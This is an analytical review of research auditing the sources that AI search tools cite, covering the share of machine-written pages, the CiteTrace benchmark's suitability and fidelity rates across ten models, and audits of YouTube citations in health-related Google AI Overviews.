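A blog, a company page or a research paper keeps its type score even if a language model wrote it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for AI-written pages among the citations of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked 712 questions about health, politics and the environment, and could extract text from 19,154 of the 26,266 sources they collected. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, classed 3,056 of these 19,154 (about 16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-written. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

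Allaham and Diakopoulos describe environmental questions as the worst affected. Those questions had the most flagged sources, but in their figures a larger share of the sources for health questions was flagged, 16.3% against 13.3%. The counts for the three topics add up to more than 3,056, perhaps because some pages appear under several search tools, so this comparison is rough.

Some sites seem to consist largely of machine-written text. Pangram flagged all 41 of the cited pages from biologyinsights.com. But the 35 sites with the most flagged pages accounted for only about a quarter of all flagged pages, and two-thirds of the sites with any flagged pages had just one. Blocking the worst sites would therefore leave most of the flagged pages in place.

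*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI Overviews on YMYL queries cited machine-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for where pages ranked in the search results. The adjustment was meant to test whether these pages are cited simply because the web is full of them. The difference came mainly from cited pages that were not among the retrieved results, and it was largest at high ranks. This doesn't prove that Google's system favors machine writing as such, because these pages may match the wording of common questions more closely or have a layout that is easier to extract.

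Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated* seems to use the same data as the Kakimov study. It describes 29,000 YMYL queries from the same collection of real Bing searches. Machine-written pages made up 12.8% of citations from outside Google's top 100 results and 7.7% of those from inside. Lambert works for Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector and whose founder co-wrote the Kakimov study. The two studies should probably count as one piece of evidence, from people with a commercial interest in the problem.

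Estimates of the share of machine-written sources vary widely. Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, from a search marketing company, gives by far the highest, because it includes any page with some AI assistance:

| Source | What it covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert | AI Overviews, YMYL queries | 10.4% machine-written |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Four AI search tools, three topics | 16% machine-written |
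| Jacques and colleagues | ChatGPT, health; 305 pages that a detector could classify | 22.6% machine-written |
| Ahrefs | AI Overviews | 87.8% at least AI-assisted |

### How far to trust the detectors

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram before using it. It correctly classified 200 human texts from before ChatGPT's release and 200 texts they had generated with recent models. They then ran it on 105 articles from seven news sites that journalists had identified as machine-written, and it missed 31.4% of them. Another detector, GPTZero, missed about as many but disagreed with Pangram on 19 of the articles. If Pangram missed the same share of machine-written pages in the audit and never flagged a human one, the true share of machine-written pages would be about 23%, not 16%.

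False alarms are harder to rule out. Pangram flagged 11 of 77 cited pages on earth.gov, a US government site, and 44 of 1,078 on PubMed Central. Allaham and Diakopoulos class PubMed Central as a government site, but it is a government-run archive of journal articles by outside researchers. Some of those researchers may have used a chatbot to polish their English, which is very different from having it invent a health article.

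Pangram could also be wrong about all 44. The human texts in the test included only 50 research abstracts. Pangram made no errors on them, but with so few texts its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, which is more than the 4.1% of PubMed Central pages it flagged. The company reports a far lower error rate, around one in 10,000, but the test was too small to confirm it and included no government web pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos also looked for disclosures of AI use on 200 flagged pages and found none, so they couldn't confirm the flags that way.

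Even a correct flag for machine authorship shows only how a page was produced. A health agency might have a model draft a leaflet and a doctor correct it, and many people write inaccurate pages without AI. For a YMYL question, machine authorship is weak evidence that a page is wrong, but it is a good reason to check whether anyone qualified has reviewed the page.

### Type scores against page scores

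Page scores take much more work to validate than to produce. Running costs need not differ much between page scoring and the matrix, since a model reads each page in both. But the matrix covers every medical citation with six cells, and a small expert panel could check them all. To validate page scores for factual accuracy, someone with medical training has to read a decent sample of medical pages. SourceBench's sample of 45 pages, on general questions and graded by two students, falls far short of that.

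Scoring by source type gives every medical blog the same mark, but the type labels are about as error-prone as simple page checks. The software that Agnoli and colleagues used matched human coders on 84% of judgements, about the same rate as GPT-4o-mini's for source types. A wrong type label can distort a score more than a wrong page check, because it can move a page from 5 to 1. An error on one of SourceBench's eight metrics changes the total much less, but a serious fault on one metric may also barely lower it.

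Scores based on source type are harder to game than scores based on page features. A supplement seller can't easily become a government agency, but it can quickly add a reviewer's name, a recent date and a list of references. Many commercial health sites already state that their pages are medically reviewed. Some of those reviews are no doubt thorough, but a score that counts the statement can't distinguish them from token ones. Such signals will become less informative once companies know that AI search rewards them. Type labels can also be gamed, because a model that assigns them from web addresses and page text might mistake a site with an official-sounding name for an official one.

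The strongest argument for page scores is that they can be fairer to good independent writers. The matrix gives a paediatrician's blog a 1 whatever she writes, while a page score can reflect her qualifications and evidence. But a score that relies on prominence and editorial process will favour large publishers almost as much as the matrix does. In the study by Jacques and colleagues, small practices had a median domain authority of 21, against 73 for commercial health sites, and a doctor who works alone has no colleague to sign a medical review.

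For high-stakes questions, it would make sense to use the type of source to decide how much checking a page needs. A health agency's leaflet might need only a check of its date and relevance. The paediatrician's blog could pass once her licence had been verified and its main claims compared with official guidance. The hospital's video would count as published by the hospital, whatever site hosts it. Any page that makes a dangerous claim should fail, however well it scores on everything else.

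## A benchmark of ten AI models: how often the cited sources are unsuitable

Seo and colleagues used their matrix to score the sources that AI models cite. They put 11,200 questions to ten models and scored 761,495 citations, about 190 times as many as in SourceBench. They named the dataset CiteTrace.

Overall, 27.1% of the citations fail on suitability. The rate is 38.3% for pages about medicine, law and finance and 21.1% for all other pages. The paper's tables indicate that the gap arises because the matrix sets harsher scores for these subjects, although the models cite stricter types of source on them.

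### How the benchmark works

The questions are the titles of posts on Stack Exchange. Seo and colleagues began with more than 182 of its communities and kept 28, among them Law, Parenting and Stack Overflow. They were interested in commercial bias, so they dropped subjects such as mathematics and history, where companies have little reason to distort the answers. From each community they drew 400 questions posted in 2018 or later with a score of at least 5 from other users. Without this equal split, Stack Overflow would have supplied 82% of the questions.

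The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, Seo and colleagues sent every title to each model through its API, the interface for software developers, with the company's own search tool switched on. They told the models to search and to give an accurate, comprehensive answer, but did not ask for any particular kind of source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the rates describe search tools as of that spring.

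The models returned 1,271,046 citations. Seo and colleagues managed to download the page for 802,945 of them, then removed those in which the cited passage was too short, consisted of code or was otherwise impossible to judge. GPT-4o-mini labelled the remaining pages by subject and source type. It also compared each passage in an answer with the page cited for it, using a five-point scale for fidelity:

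| Score | Verdict | What it means | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Supported | The page makes the claim | 61.2% |
| 4 | Amplified | The answer makes the claim stronger or broader than the page does | 7.1% |
| 3 | Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% |
| 2 | Misattributed | The page has related content but makes the claim about something else, or not at all | 6.1% |
| 1 | Fabricated | The claim is not on the page | 24.5% |

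Scores of 1 and 2 count as fidelity failures, which gives a failure rate of 30.6%. A citation passes even if the page contradicts the answer, because Seo and colleagues reason that a reader who opens the page will at least find the claim discussed there. Few citations fall into this group, so the choice hardly affects the failure rate.

"Fabricated" is also too harsh a word for many of these cases. In one of the paper's examples, a Grok model correctly lists the layers of an early image-recognition system but cites a tutorial that doesn't give those details. They come from the system's original paper.

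### The results by model

| Model | Suitability failures | Fidelity failures | Official or research sources | Blogs and social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 42.3% | 59.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.2% | 44.8% | 48.9% | 13.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 24.6% | 42.6% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (non-reasoning) | 24.8% | 40.5% | 26.9% | 26.7% |
| Sonar | 30.0% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 33.7% |
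| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.1% | 33.1% | 19.9% | 32.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.1% | 12.3% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 31.5% | 18.0% | 20.2% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% | 13.1% | 21.8% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.5% | 30.0% | 18.1% | 33.3% |

GPT-5 took more than half of its citations from official or research sources and hardly any from blogs. Every other model except GPT-5 mini took at least a quarter from blogs. Company pages made up about 21% of citations for nearly every model, so they explain little of the difference between models.

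Most of the failures are mild by the matrix's standards. Only 5.6% of all citations score 1, while 21.5% score 2. Another 33.3% score 3, just above the pass mark. Counting these borderline sources as failures would raise the overall failure rate from 27% to 60%.

The models were not compared on quite the same questions, because some answers had no citations, or none that survived the download and filtering. Dividing each model's scored citations by its average per answer gives about 6,600 scored answers out of 11,200 for GPT-5, about 6,100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 10,700 for Sonar. The differences in questions can't easily explain GPT-5's large lead, but they could well explain the small differences among the bottom six models.

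### Why faithful models had weaker sources

The models' ranking on fidelity is almost the reverse of their ranking on suitability. OpenAI's two models together have the lowest suitability failure rate of any company, 11.7%, and the highest fidelity failure rate, 43.8%. Anthropic's models fail on suitability 31.3% of the time and on fidelity 12.9% of the time. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two failure rates is −0.85. Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which models that cite sources faithfully choose less suitable ones.

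A plausible reason is that a blog post often answers a question in one plain sentence, which a model can repeat almost word for word. An official page may offer only a table or a regulation, and the more the model has to interpret, the less its sentence will resemble the page. GPT-5, for example, calculated a Covid survival rate itself from US government figures and cited the government for it.

But some of the pattern may come from the way Seo and colleagues measured fidelity. Anthropic's and Google's APIs mark which passage a citation belongs to. The other three companies' APIs only mark where the citation appears, so the researchers treated the two sentences before it as the cited passage. They accept that those sentences may include claims the source was never meant to support. In the released data, passages from GPT-5 mini are often entire bullet points, whereas Claude's tend to be single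 sentences. The longer passages would make OpenAI look less faithful, compared with Anthropic, than it is.

Many long pages in the released data have a recorded length of exactly 10,000 characters, including a US Department of Education guide that GPT-5 mini cited repeatedly. The paper gives a limit of 50,000, but the repeated figure suggests that the texts were cut off at 10,000. If GPT-4o-mini was given only the shortened text, any claim from later in the document would look fabricated. Long documents are more likely to be official guidance or research papers, the types that OpenAI's models cited most.

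The same problem is worse for some forum pages. For the question about students seeing faculty members undressed in a gym, Google's and xAI's models cited the original Stack Exchange thread 23 times. The stored text of that thread is only 104 characters long, so it can't be the whole discussion and may be a notice that the site blocks automated visitors. GPT-4o-mini marked all 23 citations as fabricated. Google's and xAI's models cited forums and wikis more than the other models did, so such faults would raise their fidelity failure rates most.

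The correlation reflects differences among five companies more than among ten separate models, because models from the same company behave alike. Perplexity's two models also don't fit the correlation. Sonar Reasoning Pro has a fidelity failure rate 16 points lower than Sonar's, yet its suitability is only 1.5 points worse. So there seems to be no necessary trade-off between fidelity and suitability.

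Seo and colleagues also report that suitability and fidelity fail independently of each other, because 0.42% of citations fail on suitability, fidelity and purpose all at once, which is exactly the product of the three separate rates. But any two of the three could still be linked. The overlaps in the paper imply that about 6.6% of citations fail on both suitability and fidelity, compared with the 8.3% expected if the two were unrelated. About 24% of the unsuitable citations fail on fidelity, compared with 33% of the suitable ones. The trade-off therefore also appears faintly among individual citations, although the measurement problems could produce it there too.

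*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), a separate study of four assistants, supports the more modest point that an answer's fidelity to its sources reveals little about their quality. It found that GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat all grounded their answers well in the pages they cited, but their scores diverged when the researchers counted only claims supported by credible outlets. The assistants rarely cited sources the study classed as non-credible, a much more favorable result than CiteTrace's 27.1%. The two studies measure different things, since an ordinary health blog fails on the matrix without having a reputation for falsehood.

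### How much the provider matters

Models from the same provider got similar suitability scores. Seo and colleagues calculate that the provider accounts for 96% of the variance in suitability and 88% of the variance in fidelity. They infer that the search backend largely determines which types of source an answer cites, before the model starts to write.

The 96% is a share of the differences between the ten models' average scores, and those differences are, by the paper's estimate, only about 4% of the variation among individual citations. The company behind a model would therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular link in its answer was suitable.

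The difference between providers also comes mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and Perplexity use different search systems but have almost the same suitability failure rates, at 31.3%, 31.4% and 30.5%. xAI's rate is somewhat lower, at 24.7%, and OpenAI's is much lower.

Seo and colleagues tried to isolate the model's contribution by comparing pairs of models that use the same company's search tool. The larger model did not reliably do better than the smaller one. Claude Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude Haiku on both suitability and fidelity, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Flash on suitability but worse on fidelity.

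They also compared models that reason step by step before answering with models that don't. Perplexity's reasoning model, Sonar Reasoning Pro, had far fewer fidelity failures than Sonar (18.0% against 34.1%), but suitability was almost the same. Their explanation is that reasoning helps a model use a page well but happens too late to change which pages the search returned. Sonar also often attaches several links to one sentence, which may contribute to the gap. In its answer to the gym question, it cited five pages on student records for its opening claim that privacy law doesn't cover nudity. None of them addresses the point, so one sentence produced five failures. Sonar Reasoning Pro gave far fewer citations per answer. In xAI's pair, the reasoning model was slightly worse on fidelity, by about two points, so these results don't establish a general benefit.

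The search backend is a weaker explanation for the difference between OpenAI's two models. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had the same search tool, but GPT-5's suitability failure rate was little more than half of GPT-5 mini's. One reason may be that the model writes the queries and chooses which results to cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that AI agents cited between 1.7% and 34.0% of the pages their searches returned in recorded real-world use, and between 10.6% and 40.0% in controlled tests. A model that cites so few of its results could in principle leave out the blogs.

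How much the model can leave out also depends on the version of the search tool. Seo and colleagues used the basic version of Anthropic's web search tool. Later versions let Claude write code that filters the results before it reads them. This filtering might reduce the number of unsuitable sources or only remove irrelevant ones, and CiteTrace can't show which.

To separate the effect of the backend from that of the model, researchers would have to give several models the same retrieved pages, and then give one model pages from several backends. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that they couldn't do it because companies' search systems are closed. The smaller experiment in SourceBench did mix models and search tools, and its results suggested that both matter.

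### From single citations to whole answers

Failures add up over an answer with many links. For five of the models, the table gives the share of answers with at least one failing citation:

| Model | Scored citations per answer | Answers with an unsuitable source | Answers with any kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 21.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 51.8% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 54.4% | 94.0% |
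| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 9.0 | 54.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 70.6% | 89.5% |

The paper's headline claim that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation comes from the last column. The 96% is the share of one model's answers, not of users, and is mostly due to fidelity failures. For unsuitable sources alone, the share ranges from 21.9% to 70.6% across the ten models.

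The number of links strongly affects whether an answer includes an unsuitable source. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku have nearly the same failure rate per citation, but Sonnet cites more than twice as many pages, so its answers are more likely to include an unsuitable one. That doesn't make Sonnet's answers worse. A parent who gets ten links to health agencies and one to a blog is better off than a parent who gets a single link to a news story, yet only the first parent's answer counts as exposed.

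Unsuitable sources also cluster in certain answers. If Sonnet's citations were unsuitable at random, an answer with the average of 12.7 citations would contain at least one unsuitable source about 99% of the time. The actual share is 70.6%, so many of its answers have none while others have several. This is partly because the links in an answer tend to share a subject, and no source type counts as unsuitable for shopping or everyday topics.

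Clustering also explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than Sonnet in this count, even though the two have the same number of citations and almost the same failure rate. Gemini may cite one page many times. In its answer to the gym question, it cited the same Stack Exchange thread for ten passages. If the question had been medical, the thread would have added ten failures but only one exposed answer.

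Counting exposed answers doesn't measure how much of each answer depends on the bad source. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* found that Qwen Chat generally avoided non-credible sources, but when it did cite one, about 60% of the factual claims in the answer rested on such sources. An assistant like that would have a low exposure rate, but its few exposed answers would be mostly unreliable.

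### Are the sources really worse on YMYL subjects?

Seo and colleagues use the large gap between 38.3% and 21.1% to argue that search tools should filter sources by subject on YMYL topics. But a failure rate depends on both which sources the models cite and how strictly the matrix scores them, and the matrix is much stricter on YMYL subjects. In medicine, law and finance, 8 of the 18 combinations of subject and source type count as failures, compared with 5 of the 42 in the other subjects. For example, a blog about pasta passes but one about dehydration fails. A model that cited the same mix of sources on every subject would therefore still appear to do worse on medicine.

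Seo and colleagues don't separate the two effects, but their published counts make it possible. The matrix gives a score of 1 in only four cells: forums and wikis, and blogs and social media, in medicine and in law. The 42,703 citations that scored 1 must therefore be all the medical and legal citations of those types. Subtracting them from the totals for each type gives the number in every other subject:

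| | Medicine and law | All other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Scored citations | 182,567 | 578,928 |
| From forums, wikis, blogs or social media | 42,703 | 282,472 |
| Share | 23.4% | 48.8% |

The models drew on forums and blogs less than half as often for medical and legal pages as for everything else.

A second calculation, which includes finance, applies the dataset's overall mix of source types to every subject. Forums, blogs and company pages make up 63.8% of that mix, and all of them fail in medicine and law. In finance only forums and blogs fail, and they make up 42.7%. Weighting these shares by the number of citations in each subject gives a YMYL failure rate of about 57%. The same method gives about 24% for the other subjects. The matrix alone would therefore have produced a gap of about 33 percentage points. The actual gap is about 17, because the models cited a better mix of sources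 on YMYL subjects than they did overall.

The average scores support the same conclusion. Official and research sources always score 5 on YMYL subjects, and nothing scores 4, so the share of these sources can be calculated from the mean score and the failure rate. They make up about 38% of YMYL citations, compared with about 20% of other citations.

The cause of this better result isn't clear. The models may select official sources more often for serious questions, or the search backends may rank those sources higher. The web may also contain more official pages about law and medicine than about topics such as bicycles. The topic labels could contribute too, if GPT-4o-mini tends to label government pages as law, as it did with the US tax authority's page on delaying a tax debt.

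Even so, if forums, blogs and company sites are as unreliable on these subjects as the panel of experts assumed, 38.3% of the YMYL citations came from sources that people shouldn't depend on. But the figures don't support the idea that AI search cites unsuitable sources more often when the stakes are high.

### What the missing pages do to the rates

Seo and colleagues could not download the page for 36.8% of the citations, and the losses were very uneven:

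| Kind of site | Addresses that could not be downloaded |
|---|---|
| Forums and question-and-answer sites | 67.9% |
| Blogs and social media | 55.0% |
| Academic | 37.0% |
| Government and nonprofit | 33.3% |
| Commercial and other | 28.6% |
| News | 19.6% |

Many forums block automated visitors, so their pages are missing from the benchmark. Because forums and blogs score badly on "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) subjects, Seo and colleagues treat the suitability failure rates they measured as lower bounds. They estimate that including the missing pages would raise the YMYL failure rate by 7 to 9 percentage points.

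That is reasonable for medicine and law, but less so for the overall rate of 27.1%, because forums fail in only three of the ten subject domains. In programming they get the top score, so each lost Stack Overflow page would have counted as a success.

Losing PDFs, on the other hand, inflates the suitability failure rate. The download software could not read PDFs and Office documents, which made up about a quarter of the lost citations. Court rulings, clinical guidelines and research papers are often PDFs, and nearly all of those would have passed. The paper acknowledges this inflation, yet a few lines later it calls the rate a conservative lower bound. GPT-5 was the most affected, with PDFs making up 16.8% of its citations, so its true rate could be lower than 8.0%. Because there are errors in both directions, the true overall rate might be above or below 27.1%.

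The missing pages are unlikely to overturn the comparison between YMYL and other subjects. Forums and blogs would reach the same share in medicine and law as elsewhere only if the lost citations included about 90,000 medical and legal ones from such sites and none on other subjects. That 90,000 is more than twice the number that Seo and colleagues scored.

### Whose questions, and whose answers

The benchmark covers few of the questions that a worried parent or tenant would ask. Only four of the 28 communities are mainly about medicine, law or managing money: Medical Sciences, Law, Personal Finance & Money and Quantitative Finance. They supplied 1,600 of the 11,200 questions, or 14%, whereas YMYL pages make up 35% of the citations. Many of those pages must have been cited in answers to questions about politics, work, travel or economics.

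The four communities also attract people who know the field. Medical Sciences describes its audience as medical and allied health professionals, and Quantitative Finance is for finance professionals and academics. A question about the theoretical bounds on VIX futures will probably lead a search tool to research papers, while a question about whether to lend money to a brother-in-law may lead it to blogs. CiteTrace could therefore make AI search look better on YMYL questions than it is for the general public.

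On the other hand, each question already has a thread on Stack Exchange, which a model can find and cite. This gives forums an advantage they wouldn't have with a new question. The size of this advantage is hard to estimate because so many forum pages are missing.

One small model, GPT-4o-mini, produced all the labels and fidelity scores. In a sample of 200, it agreed with the human majority on 90.5% of fidelity verdicts, a higher rate than for source types. It gave the worst fidelity scores to models from OpenAI, its own developer, which suggests that it didn't favour them. A different judge could still change the rates for all the models.

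A larger uncertainty is whether results from an API apply to the apps people use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) sent the same prompts to an API and to the matching chat interface. On a set of questions about social bias, only 4% of the cited web addresses appeared in both. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), which studied ChatGPT 5.2 to 5.5, also found that OpenAI's API only partly reproduces what the web version of ChatGPT cites. The match was better for websites than for individual pages. This reduces the concern somewhat, because suitability depends more on the type of publisher than on the exact page.

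For health questions the difference may be much greater. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health questions, compared three companies' apps with their APIs. About 20% of the API answers had no citations, compared with 7% of the app answers. OpenAI's API model, GPT-5.4 mini, cited only 31 websites in the whole audit, and 97% of its citations in English went to ten websites. The ChatGPT app cited 641 websites in English alone. If GPT-5 drew on a similarly short list in CiteTrace, its failure rate of 8.0% may be a poor guide to the links that ChatGPT's users see.

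## Audits of live AI search on health questions

Researchers can audit Google's AI Overviews by typing in health questions and recording the links cited. In two such audits, YouTube ranked first and second, respectively, among the cited sites. A third audit, which used trending searches, found that AI Overviews cited more credible sites than the rest of the results page. The teams ran different searches and compared the citations with different parts of the page, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

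### YouTube in German health searches

Deda (2026), in *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*, reports on the largest of these audits. In December 2025 the company she works for, SE Ranking, ran 50,807 health searches in German from Berlin. More than 82% produced an AI Overview, and the overviews contained 465,823 citations. These five sites received the most:

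| Site | What it is | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| youtube.com | Video platform | 20,621 | 4.43% |
| ndr.de | Public broadcaster | 14,158 | 3.04% |
| msdmanuals.com | Medical reference | 9,711 | 2.08% |
| netdoktor.de | Consumer health portal | 7,519 | 1.61% |
| praktischarzt.de | Careers site for doctors, with some health articles | 7,145 | 1.53% |

SE Ranking also sorted the citations by type of publisher. Academic research and journals received 0.48% of them, German government institutions 0.39%, and foreign and international government bodies 0.35%. The company put 34.45% of all citations in a "more reliable" group and the other 65.55% in a less reliable one.

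These groups don't match the categories in the suitability matrix. The more reliable group includes online pharmacies and private clinics, most of which would count as companies in the matrix and fail. The less reliable group contains everything else, including the broadcaster NDR, whose articles could count as news and pass. The 65.55% is therefore not comparable to the failure rates in CiteTrace.

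The very small government share also depends on how sites are classified. Deda describes gesundheitsinformation.de as the government's official health portal, and her figures for the ten most cited sites imply that it received about 5,800 citations, or 1.25% of the total. That is three times the share she gives for all German government institutions. SE Ranking presumably counted the portal among its "trusted health information providers", a group that includes sites related to government. The low share for journals is less surprising given that most medical journals publish in English.

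SE Ranking sells search-optimisation tools, and the article promotes two that track citations in AI answers. The finding that AI Overviews often cite pages from outside the top results gives readers a reason to buy such a tool. This does not discredit the counts, but the article exaggerates at least one comparison. Deda writes that YouTube received 3.5 times as many citations as netdoktor.de, but her own counts give 2.7 times.

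### Why the top site says little about source types

eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* (2026) took the study to suggest that Google's AI had started to prioritise YouTube videos over hospitals, journals and health agencies. The counts don't show that. YouTube is a single address for a huge number of publishers, while each hospital has its own. If 200 hospitals received 0.1% of citations each, they would supply a fifth of the total and none of them would come near the top of the list. In SE Ranking's data, the more reliable group as a whole received nearly eight times as many citations as YouTube.

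A small share of citations can still reach many readers. The AI Overviews had about 11 citations each, so YouTube's 20,621 citations would appear in nearly half of them if none cited more than one video, and in fewer if some cited several.

For a parent, it matters more who made the video. SE Ranking looked at the 25 videos that AI Overviews cited most often. Hospitals, clinics, health organisations and other medical channels had published 24 of them, and 21 clearly stated that the content came from a licensed or trusted source. This is reassuring, but Deda points out that the 25 videos make up less than 1% of the cited YouTube links. The most cited videos may not resemble the thousands that received only a few citations. A random sample of a few hundred would have given a much better idea of the whole.

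*Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) also looked at individual channels, using 1,920 responses to health queries on Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu across 12 countries and four languages. YouTube was Google's main source for health content, and the researchers warn that its channels vary widely in quality and authority. Baidu's AI answers most often cited the site Bohe, followed by Baidu's own encyclopedia and other Baidu services.

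Google owns YouTube, so both companies' AI answers rely on their own platforms. This might be deliberate favouritism, but YouTube also holds far more health videos than any rival, and Google can probably process them more easily than other companies' videos. Citation counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Google's reply and a US audit

The Guardian's *Google AI Overviews cite YouTube more than any medical site* (2026) includes Google's response to the SE Ranking study. Google said it designed AI Overviews to surface high-quality content from reputable sources in any format, and that credible health authorities and licensed professionals publish on YouTube. It also said that results from German searches could not be extrapolated to other regions.

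Google's first point is fair, and the check of the 25 videos gives it limited support. Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site* also makes the second point, that the findings cover only German-language searches at one point in time. SE Ranking chose Germany for its strict healthcare regulation, reasoning that weak sources there would suggest a wider problem. But rules for doctors and medicines do little to control who publishes health videos.

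*Information diversity and authority shifts in Google's AI overviews* (Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the pattern extends beyond Germany. The researchers ran 900 health queries on the US version of Google. They built a browser extension to record the results, because Google assembles its results pages in the browser and restricts access to the data. AI answers appeared for 87.7% of the queries, and YouTube was the second most cited source. The overlap between AI citations and ordinary results was only 46.2%.

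The Hamburg audit is much smaller than SE Ranking's, but it was peer-reviewed and publicly funded. Sünkler and colleagues conclude that ordinary rankings favour clinical authorities while the AI answers elevate "user-generated multimedia", which they consider a risk to public health. But a hospital's video is hardly user-generated in the usual sense. How serious the risk is depends on which channels the AI answers cite, which neither the audit nor the German data shows.

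AI search may cite fewer videos in answers to parents' questions than either audit suggests. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, examined 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. Health and wellness websites were the most common kind of source in both features.

### An audit of trending searches

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* gives a more favourable picture. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers collected trending US searches in 19 categories every day and ran them on Google, for 55,393 searches in all. They used a fresh browser profile each time so that earlier searches would not influence the results. Health was a very small part of the sample:

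| | Health | All 19 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 278 | 55,393 |
| AI Overviews | 74 (26.6%) | 7,583 (13.7%) |
| Citations | 839 | 61,212 |
| Median citations per overview | 11 | 8 |
| Mean credibility of cited sites, from 0 to 1 | 0.737 | 0.732 |
| Citations from social and video platforms | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| Claims that the cited pages support | 94.8% | 89.0% |

The credibility score combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters gets 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The researchers compared the sites in each AI Overview with the other links on the same results page. For health, an early version of the paper gives the other links a mean score of 0.674, with 21.5% of them from social and video platforms. A later version gives 0.645 and 26.7%. In both versions, the AI Overviews had a higher mean score and a smaller share of links from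 social and video platforms.

The figure for social and video platforms is not a suitability failure rate, because it includes hospital videos on YouTube and leaves out ordinary blogs, company sites and Wikipedia. A medical citation to any of those last three would fail under the matrix. The researchers excluded Wikipedia because it has strong editorial review.

More than half of all cited pages carried display adverts, but only 27.8% of those cited for health questions did. The researchers worry that publishers lose advertising income when people read the AI Overview and don't click through. They add that many good health sites depend on subscriptions or direct sales, which also need visitors.

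### Which ordinary results the audits used for comparison

The studies appear to conflict over YouTube, probably mainly because they counted different things as ordinary results. SE Ranking found YouTube first among AI citations but eleventh among ordinary results, where it appeared 5,464 times. However, it counted only regular ranked links and left out the special blocks in which Google often displays videos. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* included the whole first page in its comparison, which for health searches meant about 47 links per page instead of the traditional ten.

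An AI Overview could therefore contain more YouTube videos than the ranked links below it, but fewer than the whole results page. The two audits report similar shares for YouTube. It was also the most cited site across all topics in the trending searches, with 5.49% of citations.

The comparison also depends on how far down the page a reader looks. In the later version of *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the AI Overviews' credibility lead shrinks or reverses when the researchers use only the first one to five links. This fits the small advantage that Agnoli and colleagues found for the top five ordinary results. The AI Overview may offer slightly better sources to readers who scroll down to the videos and social posts, but may offer no improvement to those who usually click on the first link or two.

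Measures of overlap vary for similar reasons. Some teams matched exact pages and others whole sites, and they searched to different depths:

| Audit | What counts as a match | AI citations with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Deda | Same page in the top 10 | 36% |
| Deda | Same page in the top 100 | 74% |
| Sünkler and colleagues | Same source in the ordinary results | 46.2% |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Same site in the top 5 | 25.0% |
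| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Same site in the top 10 | 41.4% |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Same site anywhere on the first page | 70.2% |

Nearly 30% of the sites cited for trending searches did not appear on the first page of search results. Google describes AI Overviews as drawing on top web results, so this is a fair criticism of its transparency, but it doesn't show that the sources were worse. Citations from outside the first page had a slightly higher mean credibility than the rest (0.758 against 0.724), and 3.4% of them came from social and video platforms, compared with 18.5% of the others. However, Lambert found a higher rate of machine-written pages among citations from outside the top 100, which suggests that lower-ranked sources may be worse in that respect.

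### Different searches and different ratings

Trending searches are a poor guide to what people ask when they are ill. Sport made up 51% of the sample and health 0.5%. Trending health searches are probably about outbreaks, product recalls or a celebrity's diagnosis, for which a news site is a natural source. By contrast, SE Ranking and the Hamburg team used only health queries.

AI Overviews appeared for only 26.6% of the trending health searches, against more than 80% in the other two audits, probably because most trending searches are short phrases rather than questions. Across all topics, AI Overviews appeared for 13.7% of searches, but the rate was 64.7% for searches worded as questions and 9.5% for the rest. A parent who types "how do I know if my toddler is dehydrated" is therefore much more likely than average to get one.

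The ratings were made for news sites, and only 509 of the 839 health citations came from a site with a score. A small hospital or a specialist charity may well have no score. Reuters gets top marks in the ratings, although news gets only a borderline score for medicine in the matrix. An AI Overview that cited a news story about dehydration could score higher on this measure than one that cited a reliable but less well-known clinic.

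The researchers repeated the comparison for all topics with three other rating systems. The AI Overviews again scored higher on two of them, but both use ratings that also went into the original score. The third, which estimates reliability from links between news sites, showed no significant difference. The AI Overviews' lead on the original score also fell below 0.01 when the researchers counted only sites that the third system rated. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from sites the third system doesn't rate, perhaps including social platforms.

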